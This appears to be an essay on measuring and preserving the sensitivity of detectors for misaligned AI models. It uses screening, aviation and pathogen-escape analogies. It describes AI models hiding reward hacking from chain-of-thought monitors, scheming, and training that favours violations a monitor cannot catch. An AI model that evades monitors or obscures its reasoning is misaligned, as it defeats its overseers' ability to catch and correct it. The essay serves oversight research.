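Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so the 5 missed cancers represent about 50. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

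The correction assumes that doctors chose patients for biopsy based only on their scan results. It also depends heavily on a few cases. The corrected sensitivity would be 77% if the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found two cancers, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none.

In a study of the blood test for prostate cancer, only 705 of the 6,691 men had a biopsy. After correcting for the men who had no biopsy, the researchers estimated that the test missed 82% of tumours in men under 60 and 65% in older men (PBS, 2003). Cronin and Vickers considered the correction fragile because they estimated that one more cancer among the younger men with very low readings would have cut the area under the ROC curve for that age group from 0.86 to 0.78.

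An AI developer would face the same difficulty with the invented detector. Of 1,000 versions, the detector flags 67, including 18 of the 20 misaligned ones. If staff investigate only those 67, they find 18 cases and no misses, so the detector seems to have a sensitivity of 100%. Suppose they also examine 47 of the 933 unflagged versions, chosen at random, and classify each one correctly. They still have a 90% chance of finding neither of the two misses and reporting 100%. If they find one, it represents about 20 misses among all the unflagged versions, and the estimated sensitivity drops to 48%. They are very unlikely to get an estimate near the true sensitivity of 90%.

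Checking flagged and unflagged sessions in different ways causes a related bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test looks better than it is when positive results get a better follow-up examination than negative ones. A developer would make this mistake if experts investigated flagged sessions while a language model skimmed a sample of the rest.

### Simulated encounters

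Aviation engineers simulate encounters between aircraft to find out what an alarm misses, because they cannot wait for collisions to reveal it. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System*, built their model from about a year of American radar data, which contained 427,367 encounters recorded at 134 sites. The model captures how speed, altitude, turns and climbs tend to go together. A computer samples a starting situation from the model, then samples each aircraft's movements step by step. This produces millions of new encounters that resemble real traffic, including near collisions too rare to appear often in the recordings.

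The results depend on how realistic the model is. Earlier models allowed each aircraft only one manoeuvre in each dimension, but the radar tracks showed that aircraft often made several. Sudden changes of course are harder for a collision avoidance system to follow, so tests without them could make the system look safer than it was.

Engineers simulate each encounter with and without the system and compare how often the aircraft nearly collide. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of collision about 8-fold if one aircraft carries it, and about 62-fold if both do and their pilots follow its advice. Pilots often don't follow this advice, so Lincoln Laboratory (2018) tested version 7.1 of TCAS on 500,000 sampled encounters under various assumptions about how pilots respond.

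If a near collision happens once in a billion encounters, engineers need billions of simulations to estimate its probability directly. Importance sampling reduces the number needed by generating dangerous encounters more often than they occur in real traffic, then giving each one less weight in the result. Engineers also use reinforcement learning to search for the most likely ways the system could fail.

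Simulations can still miss problems that arise in real use. During the development of ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS on large aircraft, pilots flew 279 scripted encounters, which revealed several performance problems. A nine-month trial in ordinary airspace then showed that the traffic alerts needed changes. In service, both systems broadcast a report whenever they issue a resolution advisory. But if a system fails to issue an advisory when it should, it broadcasts no report, so investigators have to find the encounter in radar tracks or pilots' accounts.

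AI developers could use importance sampling when they review unflagged sessions. Suppose a monitor has cleared a million sessions, ten of which contain serious misconduct. A random review of 10,000 sessions would miss all ten about 90% of the time. If eight of the ten were among the 10,000 cleared sessions the monitor scored as most suspicious, reviewing those would find all eight. Reviewers would still need a random sample of the others, because the monitor may give very low scores to the cases it is worst at recognising.

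### Specimens with known cracks

Aircraft inspectors look for cracks in metal with ultrasound or eddy currents, small electric currents that a crack disturbs. According to Swets and colleagues, the only reliable way to find out which test specimens are cracked is to cut them all up, after which nobody can use them to test another inspector.

In the 1970s, the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases in a study nicknamed "Have Cracks, Will Travel". 121 technicians inspected specimens with ultrasound and 133 used eddy currents. Their false-positive rates ranged from zero to almost 100%, so they were applying very different thresholds for reporting a crack.

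Accuracy varied widely too. The average area under the ROC curve ranged from about 0.95 at the best bases to 0.55 at the worst, which is barely better than guessing. Technicians at the same base performed similarly, which suggests that the worse bases could have learned from the better ones. An AI developer could look for such differences by giving all its reviewers the same set of sessions with known answers.

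Berens and Hovey (1981), in *Evaluation of NDE Reliability Characterization*, explain that such a test needs at least 29 known cracks of a given length to show with 95% confidence that inspectors find at least 90% of cracks of that length. If the test uses only 29, the inspectors must find every one.

The Air Force also planned for misses. Engineers worked out the longest crack that an inspection could overlook and predicted how long it would take to grow to a dangerous size. They scheduled the next inspection for halfway through that period. AI developers could also assume that a test has missed something and repeat it before the problem is likely to become serious. But they have no way to predict a problem's growth as engineers can for a crack, and further training can change a model quickly.

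Ordinary rocket launches can show whether missile-warning satellites and radars detect a single missile. To learn how the system would perform in an attack with hundreds of missiles, perhaps after an enemy has damaged some of the sensors, officers have to rely on tests and exercises, which include only the kinds of attack that planners have imagined.

### Why the truth is hard to establish for AI

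AI developers could build their own test cases, but they would have to know which ones contain misalignment. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers still lack the examples needed to evaluate a detector of strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. To label an example correctly, researchers therefore need to know what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve.

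A false statement is not enough to show that a model is being dishonest, because the model may be mistaken or playing a part. One prompt from MASK, a set of prompts for measuring honesty, casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents in a facility under the White House. The president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, and described itself snapping to attention and keeping a straight face. MASK would count the reply as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues suspect that Gemini was treating the prompt as a fiction-writing exercise. When they asked it who would probably write prompts like these, it often named AI safety researchers or AI engineers.

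A prompt may also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini give up that identity, whereas with the MASK prompts, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, its claim to be Qwen was false but not a lie.

Training a model to misbehave does not guarantee an example of deliberate deception either. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The model may have learned only a response to the name, without any aim of misleading Alice. They compare this to a dog that whines at the door because whining has previously got it into the garden. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, is trying to influence what an opponent believes, and would stop if the opponent clearly saw through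 the bluff.

Deception that a model was trained to carry out may have little in common, inside the model, with deception that begins unprompted. A probe could therefore catch every case of the first kind and still miss the second. To tell the two apart, researchers can change what the model is likely to believe about its target and see whether its behaviour changes. This takes careful work for each example.

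Some researchers label a case as deceptive when the model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive. This method gives convincing positive examples, but it labels all unwritten deception as honest. A detector that only recognises deceptive wording could then get a perfect score on these labels. This error resembles verification bias, and it will matter more as models do more unwritten reasoning.

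These difficulties are most serious for detectors of hidden motives. Developers can usually establish much more easily whether a model deleted a log or told a user that a failed command had worked. They can measure how well a monitor catches such conduct without knowing why the model did it. Smith and colleagues agree that this is useful, but point out that success may reveal little about strategic deception, because a model that behaved well only during tests would show no misconduct in them for the monitor to catch.

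### Failures that the detector has never seen

Even with reliable labels, sensitivity depends on which kinds of failure are in the test. MOOD, the benchmark that Feng and colleagues used to test their narrowly trained guard models, shows how much. The second detector that they added measures how far a model's internal activity is from its activity on safe training examples. At thresholds that flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, these are the shares of failures caught with a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B:

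| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With the added detector |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds, similar to the training data | 91% | 91% |
| Trying to control the user | 83% | 88% |
| Extreme flattery | 50% | 54% |
| Jailbreaks, where a user gets round the safeguards | 46% | 65% |
| Scheming | 37% | 48% |
| Hiding the use of software tools | 3% | 9% |
| Pretending that missing or failed tools worked | 0.6% | 3% |
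| Insecure computer code | 0% | 2% |

Feng and colleagues report overall averages of 39% and 45%, which include the familiar kinds of failure. For just the seven unfamiliar kinds, the averages are 31% and 38%. The likelihood ratio of an alarm for an unfamiliar failure is therefore about 31 with the guard model alone, not 39.

The added detector also flags harmless conversations if they are unusual. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but the combination flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to the added detector's training data reduced this to 7.6% without lowering the average share of failures caught, but that is still far too high for monitoring millions of sessions. Developers also have to discover each unusual but harmless kind of conversation before they can add examples of it.

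A group of five similar guard models caught slightly fewer failures on average than one alone, because their scores were highly correlated. The researchers also trained a guard model on six of the seven unfamiliar kinds of failure and tested it on the one left out. It became clearly better at recognising the missing kind when that was scheming or hidden tool use. For most other kinds, it gained little more than it could from training on a single similar kind.

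Companies train their detectors on far more varied data, so these percentages do not predict how commercial systems will perform. But they show that a single sensitivity figure can be misleading. Suppose the invented detector catches 90% of misaligned versions when the kind of misalignment is familiar, but only 31% when it is unfamiliar. If half of misaligned versions are of the unfamiliar kind, overall sensitivity is about 60%. A clear result then leaves a 0.8% chance of misalignment, four times the 0.2% calculated before.

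### Planted cases, incident reviews and outside evaluators

Developers can plant known cases of misconduct among ordinary sessions without telling the reviewers. This tests whether the monitor flags the case, the reviewer recognises it and someone stops the work in time. The planted cases should be rare, since radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Someone also has to be able to identify them quickly, because a test can cause a real emergency, as NORAD's test scenario did in 1979.

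Under the rule for cracks, a monitor that catches all 29 planted cases of one kind probably catches at least 90% of that kind. Reaching the same assurance for each of seven kinds would take at least 203 cases, with no misses. Developers could also make the evidence in planted cases progressively weaker to find out where detection starts to fail, much as the Air Force measured detection for cracks of different lengths. But developers cannot use planted cases to learn how a monitor would handle kinds of misalignment nobody has thought of.

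Reviews of real incidents can reveal some of the alarm's misses. Investigators start with the harm, look up the detector's score from the time, and work out whether a lower threshold would have caught it. Nobody planted these cases, so they are better evidence than planted ones of what future misses might look like. But someone has to notice the harm first, and a model that quietly did poor safety research might never cause an incident that anyone investigated.

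Comparing two sources of reports can give a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. Suppose a monitor finds 40 real cases and users report 20, of which the monitor had already found 10. The monitor found half of the users' cases, so if the two sources are independent, it probably found about half of all cases. That would make 80 in total, 30 of which nobody has found. But both sources are likely to find the same obvious cases, which makes this estimate too low.

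Outside evaluators can devise tests that the developer did not consider and keep them secret, so the developer cannot train its detector on them. They can also run the same tests at several companies, as the Air Force did at its bases. In aviation, according to Katz and colleagues, people outside the design team often evaluate a new collision avoidance system, and the committees that write its standards discuss the results. But outside evaluators of AI have the same difficulty establishing a model's motives, and if a company shows them only flagged sessions, they cannot look for what its monitor missed.

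### A record of AI interval cases

AI developers could keep a record similar to the one for interval cancers. An AI interval case would be a confirmed case of misalignment found after a detector had cleared the session or model version. Developers would need to agree on what qualifies, and people who did not build the detector should confirm each case.

The company would also have to keep the detector's score for everything it cleared, along with the threshold and the detector's version. Scores take up little space, so the company could store them for every session. Full transcripts are more expensive to store and may contain private information, but without them investigators often could not tell why the detector missed a case. If the company also kept the weights of retired models, investigators could rerun an incident years later.

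Users, customers and security researchers would need somewhere to report suspected cases, and each report would have to identify the session so that staff could match it to the earlier clear result. In Britain, screening centres and cancer registries exchange records for the same purpose. The record should also include the total number of sessions or versions cleared, since ten misses among 10,000 sessions are much worse than ten among 10 million.

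British researchers follow women for three years because that is the time between screenings. AI has no such fixed interval. A user may notice a false claim within minutes, while a weakness that a model has hidden in code could go unnoticed for years. The record should therefore note how long each case took to discover, so that a newly released model does not look safer because people have had less time to find its faults.

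Investigators should then re-examine the original session. If it contained clear signs of misconduct, a lower threshold or better reviewers might have caught the case. If it contained none, the developer probably needs a different kind of detector.

A company that looked hard for its own misses would report more of them than one that barely looked. The comparison would be fairer if each company published how many cleared sessions it had checked and how it chose them. An outside organisation could also keep the record and apply the same rules to every company.

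Even then, there would be few cases at first. Burnside and her colleagues had nearly 16,000 interval cancers and could still estimate the effect of extra recalls only to within a factor of about three and a half. A few dozen AI cases would give a much less precise estimate of how thresholds affect misses. Still, developers now lack a set of real misses on which to test the next detector, and these cases would give them one.

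## Keeping a detector valid when its target adapts

A detector's past misses are a good guide to its future ones only if its targets stay much the same. Tumours and aircraft mostly do. A tumour that a mammogram misses does not pass its appearance on to tumours in other women, and aircraft do not become harder to track because a collision avoidance system has warned pilots about others. Error rates can still shift with new equipment or a change in who attends screening. But testing for an infectious disease can make later infections harder to detect, because the ones the test misses may go untreated and spread.

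### A chlamydia variant that common tests missed

Laboratories usually detect the bacterium *Chlamydia trachomatis* by looking for a particular stretch of its DNA. Two widely used tests, made by Abbott and Roche, looked for a stretch on a plasmid, a small piece of DNA separate from the chromosome. *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology* explains that the plasmid is an attractive target because each bacterium carries four to eight copies of it.

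In 2006, Ripa and Nilsson noticed that chlamydia cases in Halland County, Sweden, had unexpectedly fallen by 25%. They retested samples with a test that detects a gene on the chromosome, and 13% were positive on that test alone. The bacteria in those samples lacked 377 base pairs of plasmid DNA, including the stretch that the Abbott and Roche tests target.

Some Swedish counties used a third test, from Becton Dickinson, which looked for a different part of the plasmid and still worked. Herrmann, Törner and colleagues (2008), in *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden*, compared the share of tests that were positive in the first half of each year:

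| Year | Abbott or Roche counties | Becton Dickinson counties |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 7.8% | 7.9% |
| 2005 | 7.5% | 7.8% |
| 2006 | 6.7% | 7.8% |

Anyone who saw only the left-hand column might have thought that chlamydia was becoming less common. Herrmann and colleagues cite an estimate that about 8,000 cases went undetected in 2006. When they examined positive samples with additional methods, the variant made up 20–64% of them in counties that had used Abbott or Roche tests, compared with 7–19% in other counties. If the variant made up 64% of infections, a test that caught 95% of ordinary infections and none of the variant would have had a sensitivity of 34%.

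Patients with false negative results went untreated and infected others. *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test* describes this as a selective advantage that let the variant spread widely within about five years. Herrmann and colleagues thought the variant might also have a biological advantage unrelated to testing. After laboratories changed their methods, reported cases in Sweden rose from 32,555 in 2006 to 47,099 in 2007, according to *Repeat infection with Chlamydia trachomatis*.

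In 2008, Abbott and Roche introduced chlamydia tests with two targets, so that losing one stretch of DNA would no longer hide an infection. But in 2019 a different variant, first found in Finland, escaped another widely used test. *Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis escaping detection* (Unemo, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) reported that this test had missed 2 of 158 cases in a Swedish county over about ten weeks. Laboratories caught the variant while it was still rare there.

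### Malaria parasites without HRP2

Most rapid malaria tests in Africa detect HRP2, a protein made by the parasite *Plasmodium falciparum*, but some parasites lack the gene for it. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* reports that these parasites were already circulating in Ethiopia in 2009, before the tests were widely used there. The tests therefore did not create the deletion, but they probably helped it spread. Health workers treated people who tested positive, while people whose parasites lacked the gene could test negative, go home untreated and infect more mosquitoes.

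*Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* describes a survey of 12,572 people near Ethiopia's borders and estimates that HRP2 tests would miss 9.7% of falciparum cases because the parasites lack the gene for HRP2, the protein the tests detect. Genetic data showed that one particular deletion had recently spread through every region in the survey, which suggests strong selection. *Impact of seasonal variations in Plasmodium falciparum malaria transmission* reports that 80.8% of samples from one hospital in neighbouring Eritrea in 2016 lacked both HRP2 and HRP3, a similar protein that the tests can also detect.

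A small advantage is enough for such a variant to take over. Suppose an infection that the test misses leads to 10% more new infections than one it detects. A variant that starts at 1% of infections would reach 5% after about 17 rounds of transmission and 50% after about 48.

The World Health Organization (WHO) advises countries to switch tests when the prevalence of these deletions reaches 5%. If they can't, they should confirm results by another method, such as examining blood under a microscope. A threshold makes sense because the replacement may be worse at finding ordinary infections. If the old test catches 95% of ordinary infections and no altered ones, and the new test catches 90% of both, the new test finds more cases once altered parasites cause more than 5.3% of infections. Switching a little earlier may be better, because continuing to use the old test helps the altered parasites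 spread.

In northern Uganda, *Limited threat of Plasmodium falciparum pfhrp2 and pfhrp3 gene deletion* found a prevalence of deletions below 5% and therefore supported keeping the existing tests and repeating the genetic surveys. *First evidence of the deletion in the pfhrp2 and pfhrp3 genes* found deletions in 5.3% of samples from one district of Equatorial Guinea, but in 12% of the 763 infections that a DNA test had detected. A rule that sets a fixed percentage must therefore also specify the denominator.

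The prevalence estimate also has to apply to the right area. *Local variability in Pfhrp2 and Pfhrp3 gene deletions prevalence*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2024, gives an average of 9% for Africa but 62.8% for Eritrea.

Even a clear rule is of limited use without a replacement test. Watson, Tran and colleagues reported that manufacturers had not scaled up production of the alternatives. By then, surveys had found the deletions in 40 of 47 countries, and three countries had changed tests.

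### Checking a model and training against a detector

Missile warning officers have to expect an opponent who, unlike the parasites, plans to evade detection. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov doubted a Soviet alarm partly because it showed only five missiles. An attacker who knew that officers dismissed alarms showing few missiles could begin with a small launch. It could also use decoys or disrupt the sensors. Officers could not estimate from their record of false alarms how often such deception would succeed.

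A capable AI model might evade a detector deliberately. Training can also select for evasion even if the model does not intend it, depending on how the developer uses the detector.

A developer that uses the detector only as a check trains each version without input from it, then runs it on the finished version and holds that version back if the alarm sounds. The result doesn't influence how the model behaves, so the error rates measured earlier should still apply if the new version resembles those in the measurements. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of misalignment when no alarm sounds, which is 0.2% for the invented detector.

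A developer that trains against the detector uses its output to adjust the model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grading program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If an alarm lowers the score, the model will learn to set off fewer alarms. It can do this by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the detector does not recognise. Both avoid the penalty, so the penalty does not favour better behaviour over undetected misbehaviour.

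Suppose a developer tests 1,000 versions with the invented detector. Twenty are misaligned, and the detector flags 18 of them along with 49 harmless versions. The developer can discard the flagged versions, or it can retrain each one against the detector until it passes. Retraining cures some of the misaligned versions and only teaches the rest to pass:

| What the developer does | Versions released | Misaligned versions released | Share misaligned |
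|---|---|---|---|
| Releases everything untested | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Discards flagged versions | 933 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Retrains them, curing 90% of the misaligned ones | 1,000 | about 4 | 0.4% |
| Retrains them, curing 50% | 1,000 | 11 | 1.1% |
| Retrains them, curing 10% | 1,000 | about 18 | 1.8% |

Retraining is better than releasing everything untested, even if it cures only a few versions. But all 1,000 versions now pass, so the detector can't be used to tell whether retraining cured 10% of the misaligned versions or 90%. A developer that still relied on the original error rates would estimate the risk at 0.2% however many were cured. That estimate would be right only if retraining cured more than 99% of the misaligned versions.

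Baum (2026) analyses the incentives behind this in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*. An agent earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the agent earns an extra 10 points by breaking the rule and loses 50 if caught. If the monitor catches 90% of obvious violations but only 10% of unfamiliar ones, the agent loses an average of 35 points per obvious violation and gains an average of 5 per unfamiliar one. Training would then discourage the obvious violations and encourage the unfamiliar ones.

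A penalty above 100 points would make both kinds unprofitable, but no penalty can deter a violation that the monitor never catches. Baum argues that further training can therefore reduce safety by making an agent better at avoiding the monitor, and that improving the monitor helps but does not remove the incentive to avoid it. The argument is theoretical and does not show how often training reduces safety in practice.

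Repeated checking can also gradually turn into training. If a developer discards each version that fails and trains an unrelated one, the first to pass still has only a 0.2% chance of being misaligned. In practice, a developer is more likely to adjust the failed version and test it again. Suppose a misaligned version stays misaligned, but each adjustment gives it a fresh 10% chance of passing. It then has a 52% chance of passing within seven attempts, while a harmless version would almost certainly pass. Passing within seven attempts therefore divides the odds of misalignment by only about 2, compared with 9.5 for passing a single test.

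The developer in this example has searched for a version that passes the detector, even though no one put the detector into the training reward. The selection pressure is stronger if staff use each alarm to decide what to change. They should therefore record how many attempts came before a pass and what they changed each time.

### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Google measured the penalty's effect.

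The accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61% during training, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

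Someone monitoring only the reasoning could have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half when it had probably grown. If those features roughly track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts could have caught at most 89% of them at the start and 64% at the end.

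In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. But the run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. The figures also don't show that the model meant to hide anything. It may have just learned to leave out words that lowered its score, which would mislead a monitor just as much.

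### How general the effect is

Earlier experiments at OpenAI had similar results. *CoT Monitoring* (2025), whose title refers to the chain of thought a model writes, found that adding a reasoning monitor to the training reward produced more capable and better aligned agents when the training pressure was low. But according to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, which summarises OpenAI's results, training against such a monitor can also lead to reasoning that contains bad behaviour the monitor cannot detect.

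That second paper shows that leaving the monitor out of training may not be enough. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may begin to write safe-looking reasoning as well. The reasoning also influences the answer that follows it, so if safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to high-scoring answers, training will reinforce both. The paper offers a countermeasure for each mechanism.

In a preliminary study, Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, observed misleading reasoning in a model whose training reward did not target its reasoning. They compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model trained with a common penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour produced reasoning that did not match what it did. The model trained without the penalty reasoned faithfully.

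Accidents at other companies have had less obvious effects. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post from the safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. One reader doubted that the error did any harm, because the affected tasks mostly concerned office work and computer use, where the grader had no reason to favour particular reasoning. Another replied that a grader would naturally mark down a stated intention to cheat.

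Another comment on the post quotes Anthropic's comparison of two later models. Exposure affected 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Opus 4.8, but the reduction did not significantly change results on tests of stealth or of how easy the reasoning was to monitor. This is some evidence against a large effect from exposure, although the two models may have differed in other ways.

OpenAI also let some of its grading models read reasoning they should not have seen. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's follow-up evidence removed about 80% of the resulting concern. It considered a large effect unlikely but could not rule out a narrow one. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 1 of every 1,000 affected episodes and received a lower score each time. It could learn to stop mentioning the goal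 while general measures of its reasoning stayed the same.

The type of pressure may explain why these findings differ. Google penalised talk of shortcuts directly, whereas the graders at Anthropic and OpenAI may have paid little attention to the reasoning they could see. The OpenAI and Anthropic results therefore do not show that it is safe to penalise what a model admits.

Writers disagree about whether developers should ever deliberately train a model on the method used to detect its misbehaviour. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi argues that developers should never do this and should train only on the model's final output. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours being more open to training on imperfect signs of good behaviour, while accepting that this partly rewards hidden misbehaviour.

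If a developer has only one good detector, thezvi's rule seems right, because training against that detector would remove the only way to measure the damage. A developer with several detectors that use different kinds of evidence could train against one of them to reduce a common fault, such as exaggerated claims of success, then use the others to check whether the fault had become rarer. This would work poorly for scheming, because signs of scheming may be so rare that the developer could not tell whether the model had improved or had only stopped showing them.

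### Keeping some detectors out of training

A reserved detector is one that a developer uses for checking and keeps out of training. OpenAI took a similar approach with two models that it released for anyone to download. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company put no direct training pressure on the models' written reasoning, so that other developers could monitor it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers should, all else equal, prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice".

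Developers need to do more than keep the detector's score out of the reward. If engineers use the detector's detailed results to choose training data or pick the best of several versions, they put some of the same pressure on the model as rewarding it for its score would. A separate team could hold the detector and tell the engineers only whether a version passed. When an alarm has to lead to a repair, the developer should assume the detector has lost some of its validity and rely on another for the final check. The other detector must use different evidence, because correlated detectors may weaken together.

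Developers also need to test that the separation works. Redwood Research's post on Anthropic suggests that someone who inspected exactly what the grader received in 100 random episodes would probably have found the error that affected 8% of them. A sample of that size would have had a more than 99.9% chance of including an affected episode, but at most a 1% chance for an earlier error that affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes. An automated test can cover far more episodes by changing only the written reasoning and checking whether the reward changes. According to Redwood's review, OpenAI found its own problem after building an automatic system to look for it.

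Even with a clean separation, the reasoning may not stay informative, because training on outputs can also affect it. Models may also learn from earlier models' writing and inherit their habits. Researchers are beginning to measure such pressures directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common. If it works for concealment, developers could find the cause and change the training before an alarm becomes unreliable.

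### When to replace or retest a detector

The WHO's malaria rule could serve as a model for AI, but a developer would need a second method that can find cases the detector misses, a limit on misses set in advance, and a replacement ready when misses reach that limit. The WHO's *Surveillance template protocol for pfhrp2/pfhrp3 gene deletions* provides the survey method for malaria. An AI developer could survey a random sample of the sessions its detector had cleared, using a slower and more expensive examination.

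A 5% limit on the miss rate would not work well for serious misalignment, because there are too few confirmed cases. If a detector missed 1 of 20 cases, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. Until developers have more cases, they could count misses instead. For instance, two confirmed misses with the same cause could trigger a full review of the detector, with a deadline for repairing or replacing it. If it is replaced, the old detector might still be worth running alongside the new one, since familiar kinds of misalignment will not disappear when a new kind emerges.

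Developers should also retest their detectors on a schedule, without waiting for a miss. Planted test cases can help if they include recent kinds of misbehaviour. Retesting is especially important after training methods change or when a model gets better at working without written reasoning. Based on Google's figures, a useful measurement to repeat each time is the share of confirmed shortcuts that the model does not mention. Developers need to identify these shortcuts from the solutions themselves, because searching the reasoning would find only the ones the model mentions.

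A sudden fall in alarms should also prompt a retest, since either the model has improved or the detector may have stopped working. Swedish laboratories saw a similar fall when their tests stopped working, and Ripa and Nilsson found the cause by retesting samples with a product that detected a different target. A developer can make a similar comparison by running two detectors based on different evidence. If alarms from one fall while alarms from the other stay level, the developer should find out why before concluding that the model has improved.

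## Changing the threshold after false alarms

People who investigate false alarms all day will want fewer of them. The quickest remedies are to raise the threshold or switch the alarm off where it causes the most trouble. Either can be right, because the best threshold changes as staff learn more about a detector's errors and the downsides of each response. But staff see every false alarm and hardly any of the misses, so the evidence they see nearly always supports raising the threshold.

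Suppose a developer answers each false alarm by raising the threshold just enough that the same case would no longer set it off. Each change looks sensible because it removes a known error. Over time, though, the threshold climbs to about the highest score that any harmless case has ever had. If the invented detector's scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, this is roughly what happens:

| Harmless cases checked | False-positive rate | Sensitivity |
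|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5% | 90% |
| 100 | 1% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 21% |

Nobody in this example ever decides to miss most of the real cases.

A single false alarm is very weak evidence that a threshold is wrong. The invented detector should raise about one for every 20 harmless versions. Four or more in 20 would be a good reason to measure its error rate again, since this would happen less than 2% of the time if the rate were really 5% and the errors were independent.

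Switching an alarm off in one area can miss more real misconduct than raising the threshold everywhere. Suppose a monitor with the same error rates checks individual sessions, and authorised security exercises account for 80% of its false alarms and half of all real misconduct. Ignoring those exercises would remove 80% of the false alarms but cut sensitivity from 90% to 45%. Raising the threshold enough to remove as many false alarms would cut sensitivity only to 73%, because it would remove the weakest true alarms first, while ignoring the exercises would remove every true alarm in them, however strong.

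### The Guam crash

On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 from Seoul hit a hill about three miles from the airport on Guam, an American island in the Pacific. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died.

The airport's radar ran the Minimum Safe Altitude Warning system, software meant to catch such errors. It alerts a controller on screen and by sound when an aircraft is too low for the terrain or soon will be. From 1990 it covered everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar. Because of nuisance alarms, staff prepared new settings in 1993 that blocked every warning within 54 nautical miles. After the settings took effect in February 1995, the system covered only a ring one nautical mile wide, which was about 4% of the original area and far from the runway.

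The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, named the crew's errors as the probable cause of the crash in *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000). The captain prepared and flew the approach badly, and the other two crew members failed to challenge the mistakes in time. Fatigue and poor training contributed to those errors. The NTSB listed the blocked warnings, and the FAA's poor management of the system, as a further contributing factor.

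That ranking seems fair. With its original settings, the system would have raised an alarm about 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB thought this was enough time for the approach controller to tell the tower and for the tower to radio the crew. However, the approach controller had stopped watching the flight and did not notice the visual warning that a second radar system began displaying six seconds before the crash. The blocked system would also have made a sound, which is harder to miss.

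How the change was approved and left in place is more troubling than the change itself. According to NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), staff on Guam, at the FAA's regional office and at its technical centre reportedly all agreed to it as a temporary measure. Nobody documented the agreement, and the FAA could not later explain the specific reasons for it. In July 1995, FAA inspectors noted that the warnings were off, but only as information, because the agency had no policy that called for action. A software update in 1996 kept the same settings, and the next inspection report, in April 1997, did not mention them.

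After the crash, the FAA restored the full system in 17 days by adjusting its settings. Controllers still got about 18 nuisance alarms a day, so the original complaint was genuine. The agency also checked all 193 sites that had the system. At Fayetteville, North Carolina, staff had never adapted the settings to a new radar, and a test flight at Florence, South Carolina, revealed a previously unknown blocked area. The FAA then began to develop central oversight of changes to the settings and to require tests of the warnings whenever a new radar entered service.

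An expiry date might have stopped the Guam settings from staying in place. If the old settings had returned automatically after 90 days, someone would have had to argue for the gap again or deal with the false alarms properly. Requiring one more signature would probably not have stopped the change, since three offices had already agreed to it.

### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Engineers had set limits on an alarm for good reasons, and nobody revisited the limits when those reasons weakened.

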